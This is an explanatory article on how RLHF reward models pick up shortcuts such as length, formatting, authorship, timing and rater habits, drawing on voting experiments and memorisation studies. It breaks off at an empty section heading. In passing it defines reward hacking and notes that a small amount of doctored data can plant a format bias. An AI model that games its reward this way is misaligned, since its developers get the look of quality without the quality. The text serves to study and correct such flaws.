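# How reward models use length, timing, authorship and formatting as shortcuts for quality

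## Reward models, preference pairs and shortcuts

A reward model is a machine-learning model, usually adapted from a language model, that gives a response to a prompt a single numerical score. The score estimates how people would rank that response against others to the same prompt. Developers use reward models to train chatbots because nobody can write a formula for a helpful answer or a good poem, but most people can say which of two they prefer. This training is part of a technique called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became famous at the end of 2022, when OpenAI named it as the method behind ChatGPT.

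A reward model can predict people's choices well without measuring what makes an answer good. If the longer answer wins most comparisons in the training data, word count is a decent predictor. Bullet points, the writer's identity and when a text went online may also be predictors. These shortcuts do little harm while the model only predicts choices, but when a developer uses its score to train a language model or select text, the process favours long or bulleted answers whether or not they help anyone.

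### How a preference pair comes about

Reward models are trained on preference pairs. Each pair consists of two responses to one prompt, with one labelled as chosen and the other as rejected. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the standard set-up, in which a rater types a prompt, a language model produces two responses, and the rater picks one. In some interfaces, the rater also records how strong the preference is. An early Anthropic project used an eight-point scale with no midpoint, so that raters could not declare a tie. It then reduced every answer to a binary label before training, which removed the difference between a strong preference and a very slight one.

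The label also doesn't record why the rater preferred an answer. The dataset entry is the same whether the rater picked it because it was correct, because it was polite, or because the other answer was too long. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) attributes much of the problem to this missing information. If many winning answers share a feature such as "high detail", the model may give detail more weight on all prompts, including those where it is irrelevant.

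Many popular datasets use labels from an LLM judge, a general language model prompted to say which response is better, instead of human raters. Other datasets label responses without comparing them. Lambert reports that the preference data for two open models of 2025, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, took the chosen responses from Qwen 3 32B, which has 32 billion parameters, and the rejected ones from a model in the same family with 0.6 billion, so which model wrote a response perfectly predicts its label.

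### The Bradley-Terry model

To turn choices into scores, developers rely on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each response has a score *r*, and the probability that a rater prefers response A to response B depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The logistic function σ squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising this loss, averaged over all pairs:

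$$L = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

If the model gives the chosen response a score of 2 and the rejected one a score of 1, the gap of 1 gives a predicted probability of 0.73 for the rater's actual choice and a loss of 0.31. With the scores swapped, the probability would be 0.27 and the loss 1.31. The size of the loss gradient with respect to each score is one minus the predicted probability, so it is 0.73 for the wrongly ordered pair and 0.27 for the correctly ordered one. The calculation doesn't take into account why the rater chose that response.

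*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the procedure as logistic regression on score differences and warns against reading a raw score as an absolute measure. Scores of 102 and 101 would have given the same loss as 2 and 1. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, make the more general point that adding to the scores any quantity that depends only on the prompt does not change the predictions.

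The score is usually a weighted sum of the language model's final internal activations. In the notation of *BiasReducer* (2026), it is $r = w^{\top}h + b$, where *h* is the list of activations and *w* is the list of weights. The activations carry information about length and tone as well as content, and training can put weight on any of it.

### What developers do with the score

In reinforcement learning, the language model under training (the policy) writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The objective has two terms:

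$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* the response, π the policy and π_ref the policy's starting point. The second term is the KL penalty, which grows as the policy's distribution of responses moves away from that of π_ref. A large β keeps the policy close to its starting point, and a small one lets it move further to increase reward. The score is only a stand-in for what the developer wants. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, use "misspecification" for any case where the stand-in ranks responses differently from the true objective. Reward hacking occurs when optimisation raises the score without raising the quality it stands for.

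Best-of-n is simpler and does not change the policy's parameters. The policy produces *n* responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. In rejection sampling, a closely related method, the developer then fine-tunes the policy on the highest-scoring responses.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without a separate reward model. The derivation starts from the fact that the objective above has a known best solution, in which the policy's probability for a response is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Solving for the reward gives β times the log of the ratio between the new and the old probability, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That last term cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula, which leaves a loss on the policy itself:

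$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r|x)}\right)$$

with $y_c$ for the chosen and $y_r$ for the rejected response. Take β = 0.1. If training raises the log-probability of the chosen response by 6 and lowers that of the rejected one by 4, the gap is 0.1 × 10 = 1 and the loss is 0.31, exactly as in the earlier example. As Lambert stresses, DPO still fits a reward model; the policy just happens to contain it. A misleading pattern in the pairs therefore goes straight into the policy, with no separate reward model for anyone to test first.

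### Shortcuts and confounders

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the preference label in the collected data but is not part of the quality that the collectors want the label to measure. *Patterning in Practice* (2026), a study of how to remove such features by reweighting the training pairs, states that surface cues do predict the chosen response in the data. A reward model that uses them lowers its training loss and will do well on held-out pairs from the same source, because those pairs have the same pattern. The idea is older than reward models. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes an image classifier that seemed to detect pneumonia in X-rays but had largely learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and did poorly on scans from new hospitals.

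A confounder is a variable that affects or predicts the label and is also correlated with certain features of the text, so that those features seem to matter for quality. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give a medical example in which the confounder is expertise. Doctors tend to ask about niche topics, so the responses they get are full of jargon, and they also tend to like detailed, technical responses. When their choices are pooled with everyone else's, jargon itself appears to make responses better, and it becomes the shortcut through which expertise affects the score.

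Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also measured the effect of a confounder. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, prompts that ask for help are labeled for helpfulness and prompts that try to elicit harm are labeled for harmlessness, so the rater's aim is tied to the type of prompt. Using extra labels that other researchers had generated for the opposite aim, they tested reward models on the missing combinations, such as a harm-seeking prompt labeled for helpfulness. After training on data where aim and prompt type always matched, all three model designs scored just below 55% on the mismatched pairs, where chance is 50%. Accuracy on the matched pairs stayed high throughout, so an ordinary held-out test would not have revealed this failure.

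### Where non-content features sit

Metadata here means facts about a text other than its content, such as its length, format, author, source or posting time. Any of these can act as a shortcut for quality, but they differ a good deal in how they affect the reward model's score and in whether a policy can change them.

Length, lists and bold type are part of the response text, so the policy can set them freely and easily add more of any that raises its reward. They are also easy to count. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures length in characters, paragraphs by line breaks, enthusiasm by exclamation marks and bold type by the double asterisks that produce it.

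A response's text carries traces of its author. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier on responses from the 2024 versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek. It identified the correct model for 97.1% of new responses, compared with 20% for guessing. The traces include more than length and layout. In a second group of four smaller models, telling the models to write one short paragraph lowered accuracy only from 96.3% to 93.0%, and telling them to avoid all formatting lowered it to 91.4%.

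Reward models pick up traces of which language model wrote a response. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) trained reward models on PRISM, a set of conversations in which people compared responses from 21 language models. The input never included the name of the model that wrote a response, yet that model's identity was among the strongest predictors of whether the reward model ranked a pair correctly. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found a smaller effect when they tested whether a response's reward correlates with how typical the response is of one particular language model, compared with a panel of others. The correlation averaged about 0.1 in magnitude across five reward models, though it reached 0.2 to 0.4 for individual language models. A policy trained with such a reward model can drift towards another model's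 phrasing.

A standard reward model receives only the prompt and the response, so timestamps and usernames can directly affect the score only if someone includes them in the input. A date on each response does not cancel out of the score gap, but a date in the prompt does, because both responses share it, unless the model combines it with something that differs between the two. A variable missing from the input may still leave a trace in the text, and no one can rule this out in advance. In a second dataset, Verhoeven and colleagues found that their reward models were sensitive to which recruitment wave a rater had come from. No field in the input recorded this, and it seems to have come through in what those raters asked and chose.

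### Two hard cases

Length can be a shortcut for quality, but it can also contribute to quality. When a user asks for a detailed explanation, a longer answer is better partly because it is longer, or at least because it contains things that take up space. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note that the best degree of conciseness differs between summarising and creative writing, so no single rule about length can be right for both. They add that complete answers are rarely short. A dataset will therefore contain few answers that are both complete and short, which are the ones that could show whether raters wanted completeness or length. Lambert goes further and defends style in general, arguing that how a text presents information is tied to what the reader gets from it. A numbered list, for example, can help someone follow a recipe.

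Length is therefore not always a shortcut. Fein and colleagues offer a narrower test for school mathematics, where an answer can be padded without becoming less correct. For each problem they produced a correct answer of ordinary length (171 words on average), an incorrect one (184 words) and a padded correct one (477 words). A sound reward model should prefer the correct answer to the incorrect one equally often whether or not the correct answer is padded. They want length to make no difference once correctness is fixed, and explicitly do not aim for "global length neutrality". For open-ended prompts, more than correctness has to be fixed, including how much detail the user wanted, which somebody has to judge. Length is a shortcut on prompts where extra words raise the score without helping the user.

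Authorship is harder, because good writers do write better answers. Suppose a specialist's answers beat a layperson's in 70 comparisons out of 100. A reward model that always scores the specialist's answer higher will be right in those 70 and wrong in the other 30, which are the comparisons that required judging the answer itself.

Authorship is evidence of an answer's quality but not part of it, since moving the specialist's name to the layperson's answer would not change a word of the answer. Sometimes it is the best evidence available. A reader who cannot check a drug dosage is right to care whether a pharmacist wrote it, and a reward model is often in the same position because it cannot look up the dosage either. But the name is only evidence that the dosage is correct, so anyone who could check the dosage directly would no longer need the name. Authorship is therefore a shortcut by the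 definition above, though an informative one.

The PRISM results fit this reading. The reward models generally gave higher scores to responses from the language models that people preferred, so the association was sound on average. When a generally preferred model had written the worse response, the reward models' performance fell substantially on new pairs but only moderately on pairs from the training data, apparently because they had memorised the exceptions.

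## How timing, authorship and raters' habits get into preference labels

Some preference datasets come from forums such as Reddit and Stack Exchange, where readers vote on each other's comments. The developer takes two comments on the same post and labels the one with more votes as chosen. This produces many pairs at little cost, but a comment's vote total depends on how many people saw it as well as how many of them liked it.

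If 1,000 people read an early comment and 2% of them vote for it, it gets 20 votes. A later comment with only 300 readers gets 15 votes if 5% of them vote for it. The early comment becomes the chosen response, although readers of the later one were 2.5 times as likely to vote for it. At these rates, the early comment gets more votes whenever it has more than 2.5 times as many readers. Dividing votes by readers would correct the label, but forums rarely publish how many people saw each comment.

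The example assumes that the 2% and the 5% stay fixed. On a real site they may change, because readers can see the earlier votes and may vote the same way, which researchers call herding. Many sites also move popular comments up the page, so early votes bring more readers.

### Votes that attract votes

A comment with a good early score often collects more votes, which may be because readers follow earlier votes (herding) or because the comment is good. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, gives this ambiguity as the reason for running a randomised experiment with Lev Muchnik and Sinan Aral. For five months they added votes to comments on a news site similar to Reddit. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Science Shows How Reddit Users Are Like Sheep*, 4,049 comments got an artificial up-vote, 1,942 got a down-vote, and 95,290 got neither. MIT News reported that the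 next person to see an up-voted comment was 32% more likely to rate it favourably, and that its final score was 25% higher on average. An artificial down-vote had no lasting effect, because some readers added down-votes while others voted the comment back up. Herding appeared in comments on politics, business, and culture and society, but not in those on economics, IT or general news.

Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, ran a similar experiment on Reddit. Every two minutes, a program picked the newest post and gave it an up-vote, a down-vote or nothing, with equal probability and after a random delay of up to an hour. Four days later, it recorded the post's score, leaving out its own vote. Across 93,019 posts, a single up-vote raised the final score by 11% on average, and a single down-vote lowered it by 5%.

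In a parallel experiment on comments, an up-vote had no significant effect on the average score and a down-vote cut it by 37%. This result is less reliable, because the paper gives the number of comments as 96,486 in one place and 128,316 in another, and the three groups range from 28,952 to 35,704 comments, far more uneven than a random draw with equal odds would produce. Some comments probably dropped out after the draw. If the losses were not random, the 37% figure could be far from the true effect.

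Both experiments measured causal effects, but they found different effects for down-votes, perhaps because the two sites order their pages differently. The site in the 2013 experiment listed comments by time, so an extra vote could not move a comment. Reddit sorts by score, and Glenski and Weninger attribute most of the gain from an up-vote to the better position. In a busy thread, one down-vote may push a comment out of the 200 that Reddit displays by default. The mechanism matters less to someone building preference pairs than the fact that a random vote can change which text wins. This will happen often, because about half of the posts finished with a score of 2 or less.

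### Early comments and well-known authors

Neither experiment changed when a comment appeared, so the evidence on timing is correlational. For *Content Quality vs. Attention Allocation*, Ye, Grogan and colleagues (2024) collected about 3.16 million comments on 96,123 posts in Reddit's mental-health communities. They simulated votes arriving at a steady rate, each going to a random comment among those already posted, to find out how much of the early comments' lead came from being on the page longer. Early comments came out ahead in the simulation, but the first 30% of real comments got an even larger share of the votes than the simulation gave them. The researchers suspect that rank explains the difference, because readers look at the top of the page first and Reddit puts the earlier of two tied comments higher.

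The assumption of a steady rate is questionable, though. About 93% of the comments appeared within a day of the post, and if readers followed a similar schedule, early comments had a bigger audience than in the simulation. Part of their extra lead would then come from ordinary exposure.

The early comments don't seem to lead because they are better. Ye and colleagues had GPT-4 score every comment from 1 to 10 on seven criteria, including relevance and empathy, and comments from the first half hour scored lower than those from the next half hour. The comment that Reddit ranked first averaged 5.63, while the highest-scoring comment under each post averaged 7.83. The true gap is probably smaller, since the highest of many noisy scores will be high even if voters choose well, and the scores come from an LLM judge that may rely on shortcuts too.

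For *The News Comment Gap and Algorithmic Agenda Setting in Online Forums*, Böwing and Gildersleve (2024) collected 1.2 million reader comments from the Austrian newspaper *Der Standard* and fitted regressions to a random 80% of them. For each additional standard deviation of time since the article's publication, on a log scale, a comment got about 22% fewer up-votes and 24% fewer down-votes. A label based on the number of up-votes would therefore favour early comments, while one based on the ratio of up-votes to down-votes would slightly favour late ones.

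In the same regressions, one standard deviation more followers for a comment's author, again on a log scale, was associated with about 9% more up-votes and 8% fewer down-votes. Readers may be voting for names they know, or people who write well may attract followers. The regressions control for some features of the text, such as sentiment and readability, but not for the comment's quality.

An experiment can separate the two explanations by hiding names. *Identity effects in social media* (Taylor, Muchnik and colleagues, 2023) reports one that ran for 89 weeks on a site similar to Reddit. More than 6,400 people viewed nearly 350,000 comments, and the experiment randomly showed or hid the username for each viewer and comment. Showing names brought well-regarded commenters more up-votes and poorly regarded ones more down-votes.

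About 61% of the effect of a commenter's good reputation on down-votes appeared only when the commenter's name was visible. *A Comment on Identity Effects in Social Media* (Chand, Weiß and Gutzeit, 2024) reran the original analysis, largely confirmed it, and showed how the percentage was calculated. A good reputation reduced down-votes by 0.129 on the model's scale when the name was hidden and by a further 0.199 when it was visible, and 0.199 is 61% of the sum. MIT Sloan (2022) wrongly announced that identity accounted for up to 61% of the variation in voting. The whole model explains only about 4% of the variation in down-votes.

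The corresponding figures for up-votes are 0.424 and 0.163, so only 28% of the link between reputation and up-votes depended on readers seeing the name. Some of the other 72% may reflect better comments, and some may be an indirect effect of the name, if readers who couldn't see it could see votes from readers who did.

Stack Exchange displays badges next to an author's name. Dev, Karahalios and Sundaram (2019), in *Quantifying Voter Biases in Online Platforms*, could not assign badges at random, so they used instrumental variables. This method requires a variable that changes an author's badges and can affect the votes on an answer only through those badges. One such variable was the total views of the questions an author had answered, since answering popular questions can earn badges without making the author's next answer any better. By this estimate, gold badges had a large effect on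 votes, 1.6 to 2.2 times the ordinary regression estimate, and bronze badges had a small effect.

Such an estimate is causal only if the instrument affects votes solely through the factor being studied, which data alone cannot confirm. Dev and colleagues used how promptly an author answered as an instrument to estimate the effects of early votes and page position. This works only if promptness is unrelated to answer quality after accounting for the author's track record. The low scores of the first half hour in the mental-health communities are a reason to doubt that, at least for Reddit.

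A more direct check is to ask people what they prefer when they can't see any votes. Dev and colleagues describe an online game, GuessTheKarma, whose players judged 400 pairs of images this way. Reddit scores did not predict their choices very well. Dataset builders can correct for part of the timing problem by choosing pairs based on when each text was posted, but two comments posted in the same minute can still differ in early votes and in who wrote them.

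### Raters who compare two answers

Paid raters and chatbot users usually see both responses together, without vote totals or names. This keeps them from following earlier votes and gives both responses equal exposure. Their labels still reflect personal leanings, and they may guess who or what wrote a response.

*Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025) found that annotators who could tell human from machine writing preferred the human text, while those who couldn't tended to favour the machine's. One annotator identified every Russian news text correctly and favoured the human ones, whereas two others with middling accuracy preferred the machine's. The study had only three annotators for Russian and two for Arabic, and people who are good at spotting machine text may have different tastes anyway. Still, raters' preferences can evidently correlate with their guesses about authorship,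 even when no author is named.

Raters' preference for length is much better documented. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 29,347 responses from PRISM, in which participants rated up to four answers to the same prompt on a scale from 1 to 100. They compared answers only within a conversation, and adjusted for which language model wrote each answer and its position on the screen. An increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with a rating 5.56 points higher. The equivalent figures were 3.69 for relevance to the prompt, measured by the similarity of the two texts, and 1.93 for lists, headings and bold lines. Length was the strongest feature they measured, but it was far from decisive in any one comparison, because the best and worst answers in a typical conversation were 52 points apart.

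The study did not randomize answer length, so longer answers may have been better in ways that the analysis missed. Participants did rate longer answers as more factual and informative, and as covering more viewpoints. In written comments after each conversation, 24% of participants asked for a longer or more detailed answer at least once, while 7% asked for a shorter one. These counts were automatic, and a human check suggested that they missed most requests of both kinds. Participants who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ratings.

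This is good evidence that many raters want the extra words, but weaker evidence that those words deserve a higher score, because an answer can look more informative without containing more correct information. The typical answer in PRISM was also only 57 words long. At that length another sentence probably adds something, so the finding can't be extended to a 400-word answer that grows to 600. The weight on length was also higher for longer prompts and for controversial topics.

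The link between length and preference varies across datasets. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found a consistent but modest preference for longer responses, too weak for length alone to separate chosen responses from rejected ones. At *Der Standard*, up-votes increased with the number of sentences in a comment, but down-votes increased even more, which Böwing and Gildersleve interpret as a relative preference for short comments.

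PRISM is poorly suited to measuring the appeal of formatting because little of it is formatted. *Feedback Forensics* (2025), a comparison of preference datasets, found structured formatting in about 20% of PRISM, 47% of MultiPref and 71% of data from arenas. MultiPref is a collection of expert and non-expert judgements, and arenas are websites where visitors compare two chatbots' answers. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested formatting more directly, using pairs in which one response was a rewrite of the other with a single feature changed. Human raters tended to favour the more structured version.

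Labels also depend on who does the rating. Chen and colleagues found stable differences between participants in how much they rewarded length. *Feedback Forensics* reports that arena visitors showed no apparent preference for politeness, unlike raters in the other two datasets. A company that changes its pool of raters may change the labels even if its instructions stay the same. This may be why the reward models in the previous section picked up a rater's recruitment wave.

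Assertiveness is harder to defend as a sign of quality than length or formatting, since a confident tone adds no facts. Chen and colleagues cite 2024 work by Hosking and others in which raters judged assertive responses to be more factual than they were. A rater who mistakes confidence for accuracy can pick the wrong answer while trying to pick the correct one. Asking raters to pay more careful attention to factuality may not help, because the tone distorts their impression of it.

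## How training turns a correlation into a scoring rule

Training turns preference labels that favour long answers or well-known authors into a scoring rule. After each batch of labelled pairs, an algorithm adjusts the reward model's parameters. The calculation for the model's last layer is short enough to do by hand.

### What one pair does to the weights

In the formula for the score, $r = w^{\top}h + b$, the constant *b* cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. A step of gradient descent on the Bradley-Terry loss then changes the weights *w* on the activations *h* like this:

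$$w \leftarrow w + \eta\,(1-\sigma(d))\,(h_{\text{chosen}} - h_{\text{rejected}}), \qquad d = r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}$$

Here η is the learning rate, a small constant. The factor $1-\sigma(d)$ is the prediction error, which is one minus the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. The last factor is the difference between the two responses' activations. A weight goes up if its activation is higher for the chosen response, goes down if it is lower, and doesn't change if it is the same for both.

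Suppose one activation tracks length and another tracks correctness. If the chosen answer is one unit higher on both, both weights rise by the same amount. Only pairs in which the correct answer is shorter can separate the two features. If all scores start out about equal, every prediction error is about 0.5, so the first push on a weight is half the average difference in its activation between chosen and rejected responses. Any feature that is higher on average in chosen responses therefore begins to gain weight. Whether it keeps that weight depends on how much the other features explain the choices.

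Puri and Prakash (2026) produced an example by accident in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*. As a control for another experiment, they trained an existing reward model further on 1,000 pairs of sound medical answers, in which the politer answer was the chosen one. The politer answers also contained 37% more hedging words. On a separate set of pairs, the correlation between the difference in the two answers' scores and the difference in their hedging rose from 0.07 to 0.26. Hedging is close to politeness, so this is a mild case, but someone can plant a format bias in the same way with a small amount of doctored data.

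The prediction error, which scales each update, changes during training. It is 0.5 when the two responses have equal scores and approaches 1 when the model confidently prefers the rejected response, so exceptions to a rule the model has learned produce the largest updates against it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) calls this "a form of implicit hard-example mining" but describes the updates, not quite correctly, as largest for pairs with similar scores.

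### A rule that is right 65% of the time

Take a dataset in which the chosen response is the longer one in 65% of pairs, and a reward model that can detect only which response is longer. It adds *w* to the longer response's score, so it predicts that the longer response wins with probability σ(*w*). The average loss is

$$L(w) = -0.65\,\log\sigma(w) - 0.35\,\log\sigma(-w)$$

The 65% of pairs that fit the rule push *w* up with a force of 1 − σ(*w*) each, and the other 35% push it down with a force of σ(*w*) each. At *w* = 0 all these forces are 0.5, the majority prevails, and *w* rises. It stops when the two sides balance:

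$$0.65\,(1-\sigma(w)) = 0.35\,\sigma(w) \;\Rightarrow\; \sigma(w) = 0.65 \;\Rightarrow\; w = \log\frac{0.65}{0.35} \approx 0.62$$

By then the loss has fallen from 0.693 to 0.647. The accuracy is 65%, as it would be for any positive *w*, because the size of the weight affects only how confident the predictions are. Lambert also gives the Bradley-Terry model in its older form, in which each response has a strength $e^{r}$ and its chance of winning is its strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. In this form, being longer multiplies a response's strength by 1.86.

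A real reward model can detect more than length, but that need not reduce the weight on length. Suppose that the better answer always wins and is longer in 65% of pairs. The model has a detector that identifies the better answer 80% of the time, and its mistakes have nothing to do with length. The log-odds from independent cues add, so the best weights are log(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39 for the detector and still 0.62 for length. Length would become useless only if the detector were perfect. In this example, the detector always outweighs length, so accuracy is 80% with or without the length bonus. An accuracy test would therefore miss the bonus, although the longer response in every pair gets an extra 0.62.

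The 65% figure is close to what real datasets contain. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how often the longer response was chosen in three datasets: WebGPT (questions answered with web sources, labelled by people), Stack (Stack Exchange answers, labelled by votes) and RLCD (dialogues with automatically generated labels). They also trained a reward model on each dataset and measured the correlation between length and reward among eight responses to the same prompt. The best length-only weights in the table come from the formula above.

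| Dataset | Longer response chosen | Best length-only weight | Reward model's accuracy | Length-reward correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 0.23 | 61.5% | 0.72 |
| Stack | 59.6% | 0.39 | 70% | 0.55 |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 0.54 | 80% | 0.67 |

The dataset with the weakest preference for length produced the strongest correlation. This can happen because the correlation depends on how much of the variation in scores comes from length, not on how large the weight on length is. A model that had learned only a tiny weight on word count would have a correlation of 1. On WebGPT the reward model was right in only 61.5% of pairs, so it had probably learned little besides length. RLCD fits this explanation less well, since its accuracy and correlation were both high.

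### Why conspicuous features come first

Training reaches the best values for some weights much sooner than for others. Suppose that length and correctness predict the label equally well, but the activation for length differs by 1 between the two responses and the one for correctness by only 0.1. Each step then changes the correctness weight by a tenth as much as the length weight, and each unit of the correctness weight moves the score gap a tenth as far, so the contribution of correctness to the gap at first grows 100 times more slowly. Common optimisers such as Adam rescale the step for each parameter, which cuts the disadvantage to about ten times. If the pretrained language model does not represent a feature at all, the reward model cannot use it until training builds a representation.

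Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025) made a similar argument about whole pairs in *When Distance Distracts*. In the last layer, the size of an update equals the prediction error times the distance between the two responses' activations. For the rest of the network, the same product is an upper limit on the update's size, provided the activations vary smoothly with the parameters. When they grouped pairs with nearly equal prediction errors, the updates grew with distance, as expected. In RewardBench, a widely used test set, reasoning pairs were the closest together and got the weakest updates. In many of these pairs, the two texts are nearly identical except for one decisive mistake, such as a bug in one of two programs.

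Rescaling the updates to offset distance raised accuracy on the reasoning pairs by more than 5%, which is good evidence that distance had been limiting accuracy on those pairs. Xie and colleagues did not check whether the distant pairs were the ones that differed in length or layout. That seems likely, because a change in length or layout affects the whole text, while a bug may affect only one line.

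Researchers had described a related effect in image classifiers years earlier. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for cases in which frequent features slow down the learning of rarer ones. In its example, a network that could tell cats from dogs by the light intensity of the pictures did not learn about whiskers, even though the pictures still showed them. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) traced this to the shrinking prediction error. Once the network classifies an example correctly using a quickly learned feature, that example hardly changes the weights, and the slower features stop improving.

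In preference data, a more accurate shortcut leaves less training signal for other features. Once a rule that is right in a share *a* of pairs reaches its best weight, the average prediction error is 2*a*(1 − *a*). For the 65% length rule that is 0.455, compared with 0.5 at the start, so a feature unrelated to length loses only 9% of its training signal. A 99% rule would reduce the average error to 0.02 and remove 96% of the signal. Length alone is too weak to stop other features from being learned, but the identity of the model that wrote a response can do this in datasets such as the one for Olmo 3, where it perfectly predicts the label.

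Length can still dominate a model's confident predictions. Singhal and colleagues tracked the gap between the two scores in each training pair over several passes through the data. Most gaps stayed near zero. When the gap was large, the model usually gave the longer response the higher score, and it did so in the overwhelming majority of its confident mistakes. They suspected that a small set of easy pairs was teaching the model to prefer length, so they retrained it on roughly half of the data, the pairs with low-confidence predictions. The correlation between length and reward fell from 0.55 to 0.31 on Stack but only from 0.72 to 0.67 on WebGPT, so the easy pairs cannot be the whole explanation.

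### What reward models memorise

A large network can also lower its loss by memorising. Under the 65% rule, each exception has a prediction error of 0.65, and the model can correct these errors one at a time by storing some detail of each pair, without learning why the shorter answer won. Verhoeven and colleagues measured which pairs reward models memorise.

The pairs of responses came from two datasets. PRISM supplied 57,900 pairs from about 1,400 users. After the first turn of a conversation, both responses came from the language model whose response the user had chosen in that turn. COMMUNITY supplied 137,000 pairs from about 770 English-speaking users, who picked the best of four responses, all from Llama 3.3 70B.

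For each dataset, the researchers drew 25 training subsets and trained a reward model on each. Every pair appeared in 20 of the subsets and was absent from the other five. They assigned whole users to subsets, so that no reward model could train on some of a person's choices and then face the rest as a test. Counterfactual memorisation is the difference that training on a pair makes to the model's prediction for that pair:

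$$\text{CM} = \mathbb{E}\,[\,p(\text{chosen} \succ \text{rejected}) \mid \text{pair in training}\,] - \mathbb{E}\,[\,p(\text{chosen} \succ \text{rejected}) \mid \text{pair held out}\,]$$

If the 20 models that trained on a pair give the chosen response a probability of 0.9 on average, and the other five give it 0.3, then CM is 0.6 and the models have memorised the pair. If the averages are 0.95 and 0.93, the models got the pair right by some general rule, as they did for most pairs.

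To find out how the memorised pairs differ from the rest, the researchers annotated each response with 84 features, including length, sentiment, politeness and whether it complied with the request. They added the datasets' metadata and trained a small neural network to predict both averages and CM from the differences between the chosen and rejected responses. R-squared is the share of the variation that a regression like this accounts for.

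| Quantity predicted | R², PRISM | R², COMMUNITY |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability, pair in training | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Average probability, pair held out | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| Counterfactual memorisation | 0.39 | 0.33 |

An appendix to the paper gives 0.39 and 0.34 for the last two COMMUNITY figures, a difference too small to matter. The researchers then used SHAP values, which divide each prediction among the input features, to see which features the regression depended on.

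Much of the reward models' memorisation was of pairs in which the user had a clear preference. In PRISM, the further apart the user's two scores were, the better the models did on the pair after training on it. On held-out pairs, the gap made little difference except at the extremes, so the pairs that were easy for users were generally not much easier for the models. Verhoeven and colleagues call this memorisation a misallocation, because models should use general rules for the clear cases and save memorisation for the subtle ones.

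Part of this result may come from the set-up, because the loss for PRISM included a term based on the user's scores. The COMMUNITY models showed the same pattern without that term. However, COMMUNITY has no user scores, so the researchers estimated preference strength from prompts that several users had answered, and users received a ready-made prompt only about 2% of the time. Clear-cut pairs may also lie further apart in the activations, which would give them larger updates according to Xie and colleagues' analysis, but neither paper tests this.

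The models also memorised facts about how the datasets were collected. In PRISM, which language model had written each response mattered more than any other group of features. In COMMUNITY, the reward models did much worse on unseen pairs from users with at most a secondary education. The researchers found no difference between these users and the others in English proficiency or choice of topics, but about nine in ten of them had joined in a second recruitment wave aimed at less educated people. They conclude that the models had learned to pick up on the recruitment wave. Because the two groups overlap so much, the effect of the wave is hard to separate from that of education.

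On unseen pairs, the models relied on simple rules about length and compliance. In PRISM, length and related measures of complexity influenced predictions more than twice as strongly for held-out pairs as for training pairs. The models generally got new pairs right when the user preferred the longer response or the one that complied, but had to memorise preferences for shorter responses and refusals. A separate search for recurring patterns, without a prepared list of features, found that the chosen responses in heavily memorised PRISM pairs were often brief, sometimes a single word.

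Verhoeven and colleagues call this overgeneralisation, which is fair in that the rules ignore context. The model prefers paragraphs even when a user wants a one-word answer. But their evidence does not show that the weight on length was larger than the data justified. A model with exactly the best weight of 0.62 would give the chosen response a probability of 0.65 in unseen pairs where it is longer and 0.35 where it is shorter. If training then raised both probabilities to nearly 1, the pairs where the chosen response is shorter would show more memorisation, even though the rule was perfectly calibrated.

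All these results are associations. The regression predicts the reward models' behaviour from outside, and SHAP values explain the regression, so neither shows what the reward models compute internally. Each pair was held out only five times, so the held-out averages are noisy. Accuracy peaked after one epoch, but the researchers trained for three to study memorisation, so a developer who stopped at the peak would probably see less of it. But the researchers updated only about 2% of the parameters, which tends to cause less memorisation than updating all of them.

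The main experiments used Llama 3.2 1B, which has about one billion parameters, far fewer than the leading reward models. As a check, the researchers repeated the PRISM experiment with a three-billion-parameter model, training on each pair eight times and holding it out twice. The results correlated strongly with the smaller model's, and the same features ranked highest. The larger model memorised slightly more and did little better on unseen pairs. The researchers do not extend their conclusions to models with more than ten billion parameters.

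### Recognising an author without a name

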